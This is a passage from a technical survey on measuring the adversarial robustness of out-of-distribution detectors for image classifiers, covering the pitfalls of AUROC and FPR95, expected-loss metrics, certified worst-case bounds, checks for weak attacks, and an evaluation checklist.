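Averaging over OOD datasets can also mislead. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and both ID and OOD images attacked, ATD has an average AUROC of 0.489 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.461 for TRADES. TRADES did better on five of the six, but ATD has the higher average because it scored 0.955 on MNIST digits.

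### When AUROC doesn't move

Suppose four ID images score 9, 8, 7 and 5, and four OOD images score 6, 4, 3 and 2. Of the 16 pairs, only the 5 and the 6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. With τ = 4.5, the detector accepts all the ID images and one of the four OOD images.

An attacker then changes the scores in one of three ways, while τ stays at 4.5.

| Change | AUROC | False rejections | False acceptances |
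|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Every score rises by 5 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Every score falls by 5 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Only OOD scores rise by 5 | 0.28 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it misses the second and third rows completely. An uninformed attacker, who applies the same change to every image, can have roughly this effect. The second and fourth rows are identical for anyone who relies on the deployed detector, although one AUROC is near perfect and the other far below chance. (The 0.28 counts each tie as half a correct pair.)

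When R is zero, the false-acceptance rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even with an AUROC of 1. It is 100% if the threshold lies below every score.

AUROC can also be misleading when there is no attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested classifiers trained on MNIST digits on images of letters. The classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.927, but its average confidence on the letters was 87.9%. The one trained with GOOD, their certified method, had an AUROC of 0.990 and an average confidence of 27.1%.

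High confidence on letters does no harm if developers set τ using ID scores, because confidence on real digits is even higher. It does harm if they choose a round number such as 0.8. Since the average confidence on letters is 87.9%, at least 39% of them must score 0.8 or more and be accepted. If fewer did, the average would be below 87.9% even if every accepted letter scored 1.

### When FPR95 renames the error

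FPR95 uses a threshold, but the threshold can change. For example, if a false-rejection attack lowers each ID score by 4 in the same set of eight scores, the ID scores become 5, 4, 3 and 1, while the OOD scores stay at 6, 4, 3 and 2.

| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Reset to accept the attacked ID images | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With only four images, accepting 95% of them means accepting all four, so τ drops to 1 and the FPR95 is 100%. In the deployed system, the attack causes only false rejections.

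Resetting the threshold can also hide an attack. If an attack raises every score by 5, the reset threshold also rises by 5 and the FPR95 stays at 25%, but a deployed detector with a fixed threshold accepts every OOD image.

Published figures show that resetting happens in practice. Stoica and colleagues attacked the softmax detector on CIFAR-10 in each direction and reported these FPR95 values, in percent:

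| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID scores lowered | 74.24 | 92.40 | 99.53 |
| OOD scores raised | 92.59 | 99.27 | 99.99 |

If ID is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted. The attack in the first row doesn't change those images, so the row's three values would be equal if the threshold were fixed. If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected, and the second row would likewise be constant with a fixed threshold. The values rise in both rows, so the threshold changed in at least one of them.

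Chen and colleagues can't have reset the threshold when they tested attacks on the classifier. If they had, every detector would have rejected 5% of the attacked images, but the rejection rates differed widely. For their main results, in which both ID and OOD images were attacked, they don't specify whether the 95% in FPR95 refers to clean or attacked ID images.

They add to the confusion by calling the rejection rate "1-FPR", which elsewhere means the share of OOD images correctly rejected, as Karunanayake and colleagues explain. A high value is good in that usage but bad in theirs.

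### How many valid inputs survive both attacks?

M and R each measure one attack on ID images, but an attacker can choose between the two attacks for each image. An image is safe only if both attacks fail, so the share of safe ID images, S, depends on how many images are vulnerable to both.

If no image is vulnerable to both attacks, the attacker can cause a failure on a share M + R. If one group contains the other, the share is only the larger of the two. Therefore

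$$1 - M - R \;\le\; S \;\le\; 1 - \max(M, R)$$

with 0 as the lower limit if M + R exceeds 1. For M = 0.30 and R = 0.25, between 45% and 70% of the images survive.

Attacks can miss vulnerable images, so the true M and R may be higher than the measured values. The upper limit of 70% still holds in that case, but the lower limit of 45% doesn't.

For a softmax detector with τ above 0.5, the overlap is nearly complete. Suppose the system accepts an image with the right label but, after a perturbation δ, accepts it with a wrong one. As δ shrinks gradually to zero, the label changes back at some point, where the image lies on a boundary between two classes. The detector rejects every image on such a boundary. The smaller perturbation is also within the budget, so the attacker could have made the system reject the same image.

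This leaves only the images that the system accepts with a wrong label before any attack, apart from the effect of rounding pixels to whole values. If those make up 6% of the total in the example, at least 30% of the images are vulnerable, because M is 0.30, and at most 31%, because 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. The range for S shrinks from 45–70% to 69–70%. M also can't exceed R by more than that 6%, so a paper that reports a larger gap for such a detector must have missed some false rejections.

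Most papers report robust accuracy instead of M. Let a be the robust accuracy without the detector. An image survives only if no perturbation changes its label, so S is at most a. S is at least a − R, because an image with a secure label can fail only through rejection. HALO's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.6%, so at most 47.6% of ID images survive both attacks, however good its detector is. The lower limit requires R at a fixed threshold, which can't be calculated from the AUROC values in HALO's results.

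Anyone who runs both attacks on the same images can avoid these limits by counting the images on which neither succeeded.

### Metrics for classifiers that can reject

Research on classification with a reject option has a more detailed version of this count. For a budget ε and a fraction α between 0 and 1, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues count an ID image as an error if either condition holds:

- Some perturbation of at most αε makes the system reject the image or label it wrongly.
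- Some perturbation of at most ε makes the system accept the image with a wrong label.

The share of errors, e(α), never decreases as α grows. At α = 0, a rejection counts as an error only if the image is clean, which is the standard used in Tramèr's theorem on detection and classification. At α = 1, every false rejection within the budget counts as an error, so e(1) = 1 − S.

They recommend publishing the whole curve, because one can then calculate the expected loss for any rejection cost that falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows. For the cost (1 − r/ε)^t, where r is the size of the perturbation, the total robust loss is

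$$\int_0^1 t\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\, e(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

With t = 1, the loss is the average height of the curve. A larger t gives more weight to small perturbations. If e(α) is 0.4 for α up to 0.5 and 0.6 for larger α, the loss is 0.50 for t = 1 and 0.45 for t = 2.

The penalty for rejecting perturbed images can change which method looks best. In the table, "Small rejections cost 1" means that rejecting an image perturbed by up to 0.05ε counts as much as a wrong label, while rejecting one perturbed by more carries no penalty. The perturbation budget ε was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. CPR, the proposed method, uses PGD to search a small neighbourhood of each image for a different label and rejects the image if it finds one. CCAT trains a classifier to lose confidence on perturbed images.

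| Method | MNIST, rejection free | MNIST, cost with t = 2 | CIFAR-10, rejection free | CIFAR-10, small rejections cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.945 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

On MNIST, CPR does better than TRADES if there is no penalty for rejecting attacked images, but worse if the penalty declines gradually as perturbations grow, because CPR rejects many images with large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, CCAT fails on every image once rejecting images with small perturbations counts as an error. These perturbations are at most 0.4 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, too small to store in an ordinary image file, but CCAT still fails when larger ones are included because its error curve can't fall again.

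A penalty for rejection that declines with the size of the perturbation suits a designer who regards rejection as the right answer to a heavily altered image. It suits an operator such as a hospital less well, because an unnecessary test costs the same whether the attacker changed the pixels by one step or by eight. For such an operator, the relevant point on the curve is α = 1.

The curve also covers only ID images, so an evaluation of a complete system has to add the false-acceptance rate.

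### From rates to expected loss

Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let c_M, c_R and c_A be the costs of an accepted wrong label, a false rejection and a false acceptance. If the system mislabels a share m of ID inputs, rejects a share r of them and accepts a share a′ of OOD inputs, the expected loss per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,(c_M\, m + c_R\, r) + \pi\, c_A\, a'$$

A single input can't be both mislabelled and rejected, so m and r can't always reach M and R together. To do the most damage, an attacker picks the more harmful error for each input where both are possible.

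A clinic that uses a skin-lesion classifier might assign a loss of 5 units to a false rejection, because a dermatologist has to look at an image that the classifier could have handled. It might assign 60 to a false acceptance, because a patient gets a diagnosis that can't be right. Two detectors both have a detection error of 25% under attack. They also have the same rate of wrong labels, so the comparison can leave that rate out. The last two columns give the loss per 1,000 images.

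| Detector | False rejections | False acceptances | 50 images are OOD | 200 images are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 10% | 1,900 + 300 = 2,200 | 1,600 + 1,200 = 2,800 |
| Y | 10% | 40% | 475 + 1,200 = 1,675 | 400 + 4,800 = 5,200 |

Detector Y has a lower expected loss when OOD images are rare, and X has a much lower one when they are common. The two losses are equal when the share of OOD images, π, is 5/(5 + 60), or about 7.7%. Detection error is the same for both detectors at every π because it gives both error rates the same weight. Chen and colleagues state the underlying assumption that an input is equally likely to be ID or OOD. The metric also assumes that both errors are equally serious.

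Some papers, including the one on HALO, also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on how common OOD images are. With ID as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted images that are ID. AUPR can make a weak detector look good when OOD images are rare. For example, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images and 10% of OOD images has a precision of 90.5% if half the images are OOD and 99.4% if 5% are.

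The clinic example assumes that an attacker alters every image. If the attacker alters only some, the expected rate is a weighted average of the clean and attacked rates. AUROC averages the same way when only OOD images are attacked, so it can show roughly when a robust detector is worth using. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, false-acceptance attacks reduce the AUROC of outlier exposure from 0.906 to 0.002 and that of HALO from 0.834 to 0.675. HALO therefore has the higher average AUROC once an attacker alters more than about 10% of the OOD images.

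### Worst-case AUROC

Bitterwolf and colleagues measure false acceptance with a worst-case AUROC. They leave the ID images unmodified and give each OOD image the highest confidence that any perturbation within the budget could produce. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so they compute upper and lower bounds on it.

An attack finds a confidence that a perturbation can reach, but the true maximum may be higher. The adversarial AUROC, calculated from the attack, is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. Interval bound propagation gives a confidence that no perturbation within the budget can exceed, so the guaranteed AUROC, calculated from that confidence, is a lower bound. These results are for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The percentage for GOOD is the share of training outliers that received the worst-case loss.

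| Method | No attack | Adversarial AUROC (upper bound) | Guaranteed AUROC (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| GOOD, 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The upper bound is enough to show that outlier exposure fails under attack. ACET's worst case lies between 0 and 0.745, so these figures can't show whether it is more or less robust than GOOD. Its lower bound of zero means only that the certificate is uninformative for a network that wasn't trained for certification. The fully certified version of GOOD has the narrowest range, and even its upper bound is close to chance.

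Certified training doesn't always narrow the range between the guaranteed and adversarial AUROC. The fully certified version of an MNIST classifier, tested with handwritten letters as out-of-distribution inputs and an attack budget of 0.3, had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.033 and an adversarial AUROC of 0.538.

Softmax confidence can round to exactly 1, and an attack may push many OOD images to the same value as the ID images. Counting such ties as correct in this calculation would make a failed detector look good, so Bitterwolf and colleagues use a conservative rule for indistinguishable values.

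Like any AUROC, the worst-case AUROC doesn't depend on the deployed threshold τ, so it doesn't show the error rate at that threshold. The same certificates can give a more direct figure for false acceptance, the share of OOD images whose highest possible confidence is below τ. A matching figure for false rejection would need a certified minimum score for each ID image.

### What the benchmarks cover

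Many of the numbers in this field come from two public benchmarks. OpenOOD ranks detectors by how well they separate ID from OOD images, which gives the reporting scheme's clean detection figures. RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under attack, which gives the scheme's robust accuracy. Neither benchmark reports M, R or A under attack.

Researchers who study attacks on detectors have had to fill this gap themselves. Lyons Keenan and colleagues took their dataset pairings from OpenOOD because earlier papers used such varied datasets and attack strengths that their results were hard to compare. They took the classifier attack from RobustBench's software and wrote separate attacks for the detectors. Stoica and colleagues also used OpenOOD's datasets and pretrained networks, and added their own attacks to cause both false acceptance and false rejection.

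Combining a top classifier from one ranking with a top detector from the other is risky, because a detector's ranking can change on an adversarially trained network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried seven scores on networks trained with HALO. Relative Mahalanobis distance and the SHE score had each beaten the softmax score on ordinary networks in earlier work. With HALO, both did worse than softmax on average across OpenOOD's datasets for CIFAR-10, with and without an attack.

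| Score | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.832 | 0.697 | 0.744 | 0.596 |
| SHE | 0.858 | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.608 |
| Softmax | 0.899 | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.618 |
| Energy | 0.911 | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.627 |

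## How can one tell whether the attacks in an evaluation were strong enough?

A detector can have a high AUROC under attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. Several checks can expose a weak attack. Repeated evaluations of the same defence show how much the results also depend on the rest of the set-up.

### The 2022 re-evaluation

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found three weaknesses in earlier tests of defences. The tests of OSAD attacked the classifier instead of the detector. The tests of ACET and ATOM attacked only OOD images. The tests of ALOE attacked both ID and OOD images, but with a budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

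The paper that introduced ATD retrained the defences with a budget of 8/255 and attacked each detector's own score. It tested ATD harder than the other systems, with 100 PGD steps instead of 10. There were 26 other systems, most of them combinations of a classifier with one of four scores, and some had no defence. The table counts the systems whose AUROC stayed above 0.5 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

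| Images attacked | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ID only | 22 of 26 | 9 of 26 |
| OOD only | 21 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Both | 7 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, every system did worse than chance when the attack changed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, but several defences stayed slightly above chance when it changed only one kind. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider tests that change only one kind of image more reasonable in practice.

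### How much of ALOE's fall comes from the budget?

ALOE with the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.287 in this test when both kinds of image were attacked. Chen and colleagues had originally reported 0.913, also with both attacked, but with an attack budget of 1/255. The new test also used a different budget in training, different outliers (photographs of food) and eight OOD test sets instead of six.

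Results for the retrained network at several budgets help to separate these effects.

| Budget | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 4/255 | 0.667 | 0.612 | 0.373 |
| 8/255 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |

If both kinds of image were attacked at 1/255, the retrained network's AUROC should be between 0.373 and 0.843. The larger test budget therefore explains between 0.086 and 0.556 of the 0.626 gap. At least 0.070 must have another cause, because the retrained network did worse without an attack than the original did under attack. Some of this remainder may still come indirectly from the larger budget, since training against larger perturbations tends to worsen detection without an attack. Testing the original network at 8/255 would give a clearer answer.

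A second evaluation supports the conclusion that ALOE fails at 8/255. Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained ALOE with different outliers. When they attacked both in-distribution and OOD images with 40 PGD steps, its AUROC ranged from 0.319 to 0.414 across six OOD datasets.

### Two evaluations of ATD

ATD's developers reported an AUROC of 0.693 for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets, with both the CIFAR-10 and the OOD images under attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured between 0.350 and 0.460 on five datasets and 0.955 on MNIST, an average of 0.489 over the six. Both evaluations used a budget of 8/255.

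Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained their own version of ATD, using the original code for the discriminator but taking the outliers from TIN597 instead of the food photographs. They also trained the feature extractor without the extra images used in the original, because the other methods in their comparison had none. In a separate test, they trained both ATD and HALO with extra images.

Four OOD datasets appear in both papers. The table shows the AUROC with both kinds of image under attack.

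| OOD data | Original ATD | Retrained | Retrained with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.902 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.470 | 0.406 | 0.523 |
| Places365 | 0.607 | 0.388 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.447 |
| Average | 0.590 | 0.525 | 0.611 |

The first two versions differ by 0.065 on these four datasets, while the published averages differ by 0.204. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of test sets. The original average includes flowers (0.937) and birds (0.690), for example, while the later one includes house numbers (0.376) and textures (0.460). With extra images, the retrained version did slightly better than the original on average.

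The comparison doesn't show that the original attack was too weak. The later evaluation found lower values on three of the four datasets even though it used only 40 PGD steps, compared with the original 100. The comparison also doesn't show which change in training made the difference on Places365, where the AUROC was already lower without an attack, at 0.855 compared with 0.925. To compare the attacks, someone would have to run both on the same trained network and images.

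When two evaluations disagree, the first thing to check is the AUROC without an attack. With Tiny ImageNet as the ID data, ATD's developers reported a clean AUROC of 0.883. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and used other OOD test sets, reported figures that average 0.574. Differences between the attacks cannot explain this gap, because it exists before any attack.

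### When the gradient gives no direction

PGD uses the model's gradient to search for a harmful perturbation. In some models the gradient is missing or misleading, even though such a perturbation exists nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a vulnerable model look robust.

Suppose an OOD image consists of a single pixel with value 0.3, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.3. The network's confidence rises with the output of its one hidden unit, ReLU(x − 0.5). Below 0.5, the output and its gradient are both zero, so PGD starting at 0.3 never moves, even with a thousand steps. A random start between 0 and 0.6 has a one in six chance of landing above 0.5, where PGD can follow the gradient to the worst case, the highest confidence, at 0.6. With five random starts, at least one gets there about 60% of the time.

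Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked GOOD. They point out that the problem is more likely with OOD images than with ID images. A classifier that makes good predictions is unlikely to be completely flat around an ID image, but around an OOD image, all the units in a layer may output zero.

They used a version of PGD that adapts its step size, with 500 steps and 5 random restarts. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, even this often got stuck, because a large random perturbation at the start moved the image straight into a flat region. They made three changes:

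- They started this attack within 0.01 of the original image.
- They added a second attack that starts by raising the contrast as far as the budget allows, because such images are more likely to have a usable gradient. It undoes any step that fails to raise the confidence and halves the step size.
- They ran the second attack again from the best perturbations found for every other model.

For each image, they kept the highest confidence that any of the attacks had reached.

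The perturbations from other models mattered most for CEDA. Without them, CEDA appeared much more robust than it was. Outlier exposure didn't behave this way, which surprised Bitterwolf and colleagues because the two methods have nearly the same training objective. An attack that works on one model therefore may not work on a similar one. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their figures may still overestimate the robustness of some methods.

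Where a useful certificate exists, it limits how much further a stronger attack could lower the result. For a house-number classifier trained with the fully certified version of GOOD, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.977 under attack and the guaranteed minimum was 0.973, so a stronger attack could have lowered it by at most about 0.004.

### Adding steps and raising the budget

If more steps keep lowering the AUROC, the attack was too short. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 10 steps were enough for OSAD, but 50 were necessary for ATD. When both kinds of image were attacked, HALO's average AUROC was 0.631 after 5 steps and 0.618 after both 40 and 120.

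The step size matters too. Both groups set it to 2.5ε/N for an attack with N steps. A pixel value can then move by up to 2.5ε in total, enough to cross its whole allowed range, which is 2ε wide. With much smaller steps, an attack might never reach the edge of that range.

A result that levels off shows only that more steps of the same attack won't help. In the one-pixel example, PGD's result levels off immediately because PGD can't move.

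Another check is to raise the perturbation budget. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the true worst-case AUROC can't rise with the budget. In one test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, which attacked the ID images of an undefended vision transformer using the OpenMax score for detection, the measured AUROC rose from 0.339 at 4/255 to 0.346 at 8/255. The difference is small, but the attack at 8/255 must have missed some harmful perturbations.

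ALOE's AUROC under false-rejection attacks is also suspicious, since it fell only from 0.667 to 0.664 when the attack budget doubled. The same doubling lowered the AUROC of a version of ALOE trained on unmodified outliers from 0.658 to 0.544. ALOE may be more stable, or the attack, which took 10 steps from one starting point, may have been too weak. The conclusion that ALOE fails when both kinds of image are under attack holds either way, because a stronger attack could only lower its AUROC further.

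### Attacks that don't use the model's gradients

Transferred and gradient-free attacks use less information about the model than a white-box attack, so they should do less damage. If either does more, the white-box attack has failed, and gradient masking is a likely reason.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on HALO with the softmax score. The gradient-free one, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that move the detector's output in the direction the attacker wants. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which was 0.857 without an attack.

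| Attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.455 |
| Transferred from ATD | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.692 |
| Square Attack, 1,000 iterations | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.686 |

PGD did the most damage in every column, so these tests found no sign of gradient masking.

Such a result is more reassuring when the alternative attacks are strong. Azizmalayeri and colleagues transferred attacks to ATD from seven other systems, and ATD's AUROC never fell below 0.865. They computed each attack in a single step. Single-step attacks take little compute and tend to transfer well, but a defence can pass this test without being very robust. Their test with AutoAttack is more informative. AutoAttack lowered ATD's AUROC only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.688.

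### Attacking the score that makes the decision

An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defence. Such an attack is hard to build for ROSS, whose final score combines the median and spread of the base scores of 25 noisy copies of the input. In their main experiments, Stoica and colleagues took the gradient of the base score instead of the final score. They argue that this gives the attacker a more precise direction, and that moving the base score far enough also moves the median.

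They also tried an adaptive attack on the final score, called expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise. They ran it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 4/255, using five noisy copies instead of 25. It reduced detection performance less than the attack on the base score did, leaving the AUROC about three points higher and the FPR95 about seven points lower. Black-box attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 didn't reliably reduce ROSS's performance.

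Stoica and colleagues take these results as evidence that their main figures are not too optimistic. They cite earlier work in which averaging gradients gave no advantage unless the noise was at least five times as large as theirs.

But the result also shows that the adaptive attack was far from perfect. The perturbations from the base-score attack were within the same budget, so an ideal attack on ROSS would have done at least as much damage as they did. One possible difficulty is that the median of five scores is the score of a single copy, so its gradient depends only on that copy, and a different copy may supply the median after the next draw. Carlini and Wagner's first combined attack on a randomised detector also failed, but their second succeeded after they changed the loss.

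A stronger test would start from the perturbation that the base-score attack found and improve it using gradients averaged over many draws. It would use all 25 copies, cover every budget and keep the more damaging result for each image. The small budgets matter most because, with the fDBD base score, ROSS still had an AUROC of 0.81 against attacks in either direction at 2/255 but was already close to chance at 8/255.

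An attack can optimize the wrong objective even when the detector has no noise. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested several of HALO's scores, including the energy score, with the same attack on the class probabilities. Such an attack can move the energy score in the opposite direction to the one the attacker wants, so HALO's results with that score may be too high.

### Settings that differ from paper to paper

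Lorenz and colleagues argue that OOD detectors are difficult to evaluate accurately because attack settings are not uniform. Of the 16 detectors for already trained networks in their overview, only the Mahalanobis detector was originally tested on adversarial images. Defences designed to resist attacks were tested on such images, but the attacks differed. SAFE was tested only against the single-step attack FGSM, while others were tested against PGD.

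The settings also differ widely among papers that attack the detector itself. These are the main ones for CIFAR-10:

| Paper | Budget | Steps | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (ALOE) | 1/255 | 10 | both at once |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | 2.6/255 | 500, with 5 restarts | OOD |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | 10, or 100 for ATD | ID, OOD and both |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 8/255 | 40 | ID, OOD and both |
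| Stoica and colleagues | 2/255 to 8/255 | 40 | ID and OOD separately |

Lorenz and colleagues added attacks with fixed settings to the OpenOOD benchmark. This makes results easier to compare, but the attacks target the classifier, so they don't measure how easily an attacker can cause false acceptance. Even if a benchmark included a fixed attack on the detector, a new defence may happen to block that attack and remain vulnerable to others. Researchers can agree on the datasets and budgets, but they still have to adapt the attack to each defence.

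### A checklist

1. **Attack the deployed score.** Include every part of the defence, such as noise or a separate discriminator. If a simpler objective does more damage, report that result and improve the adaptive attack.
2. **Attack each side, then both.** Run false-rejection attacks on ID images and false-acceptance attacks on OOD images separately before combining them.
3. **Increase the steps and restarts until the results level off.** Make sure the steps are large enough to reach the edge of the budget.
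4. **Increase the budget.** The AUROC should never rise, and it should approach zero once the attacker can replace the whole image.
5. **Add transferred and gradient-free attacks.** Use the transferred perturbations as starting points for PGD too, and keep the worst result for each image.
6. **State what the attacker knows.** Specify whether the attacker has the weights, the score formula and the threshold, or only a limited number of queries.
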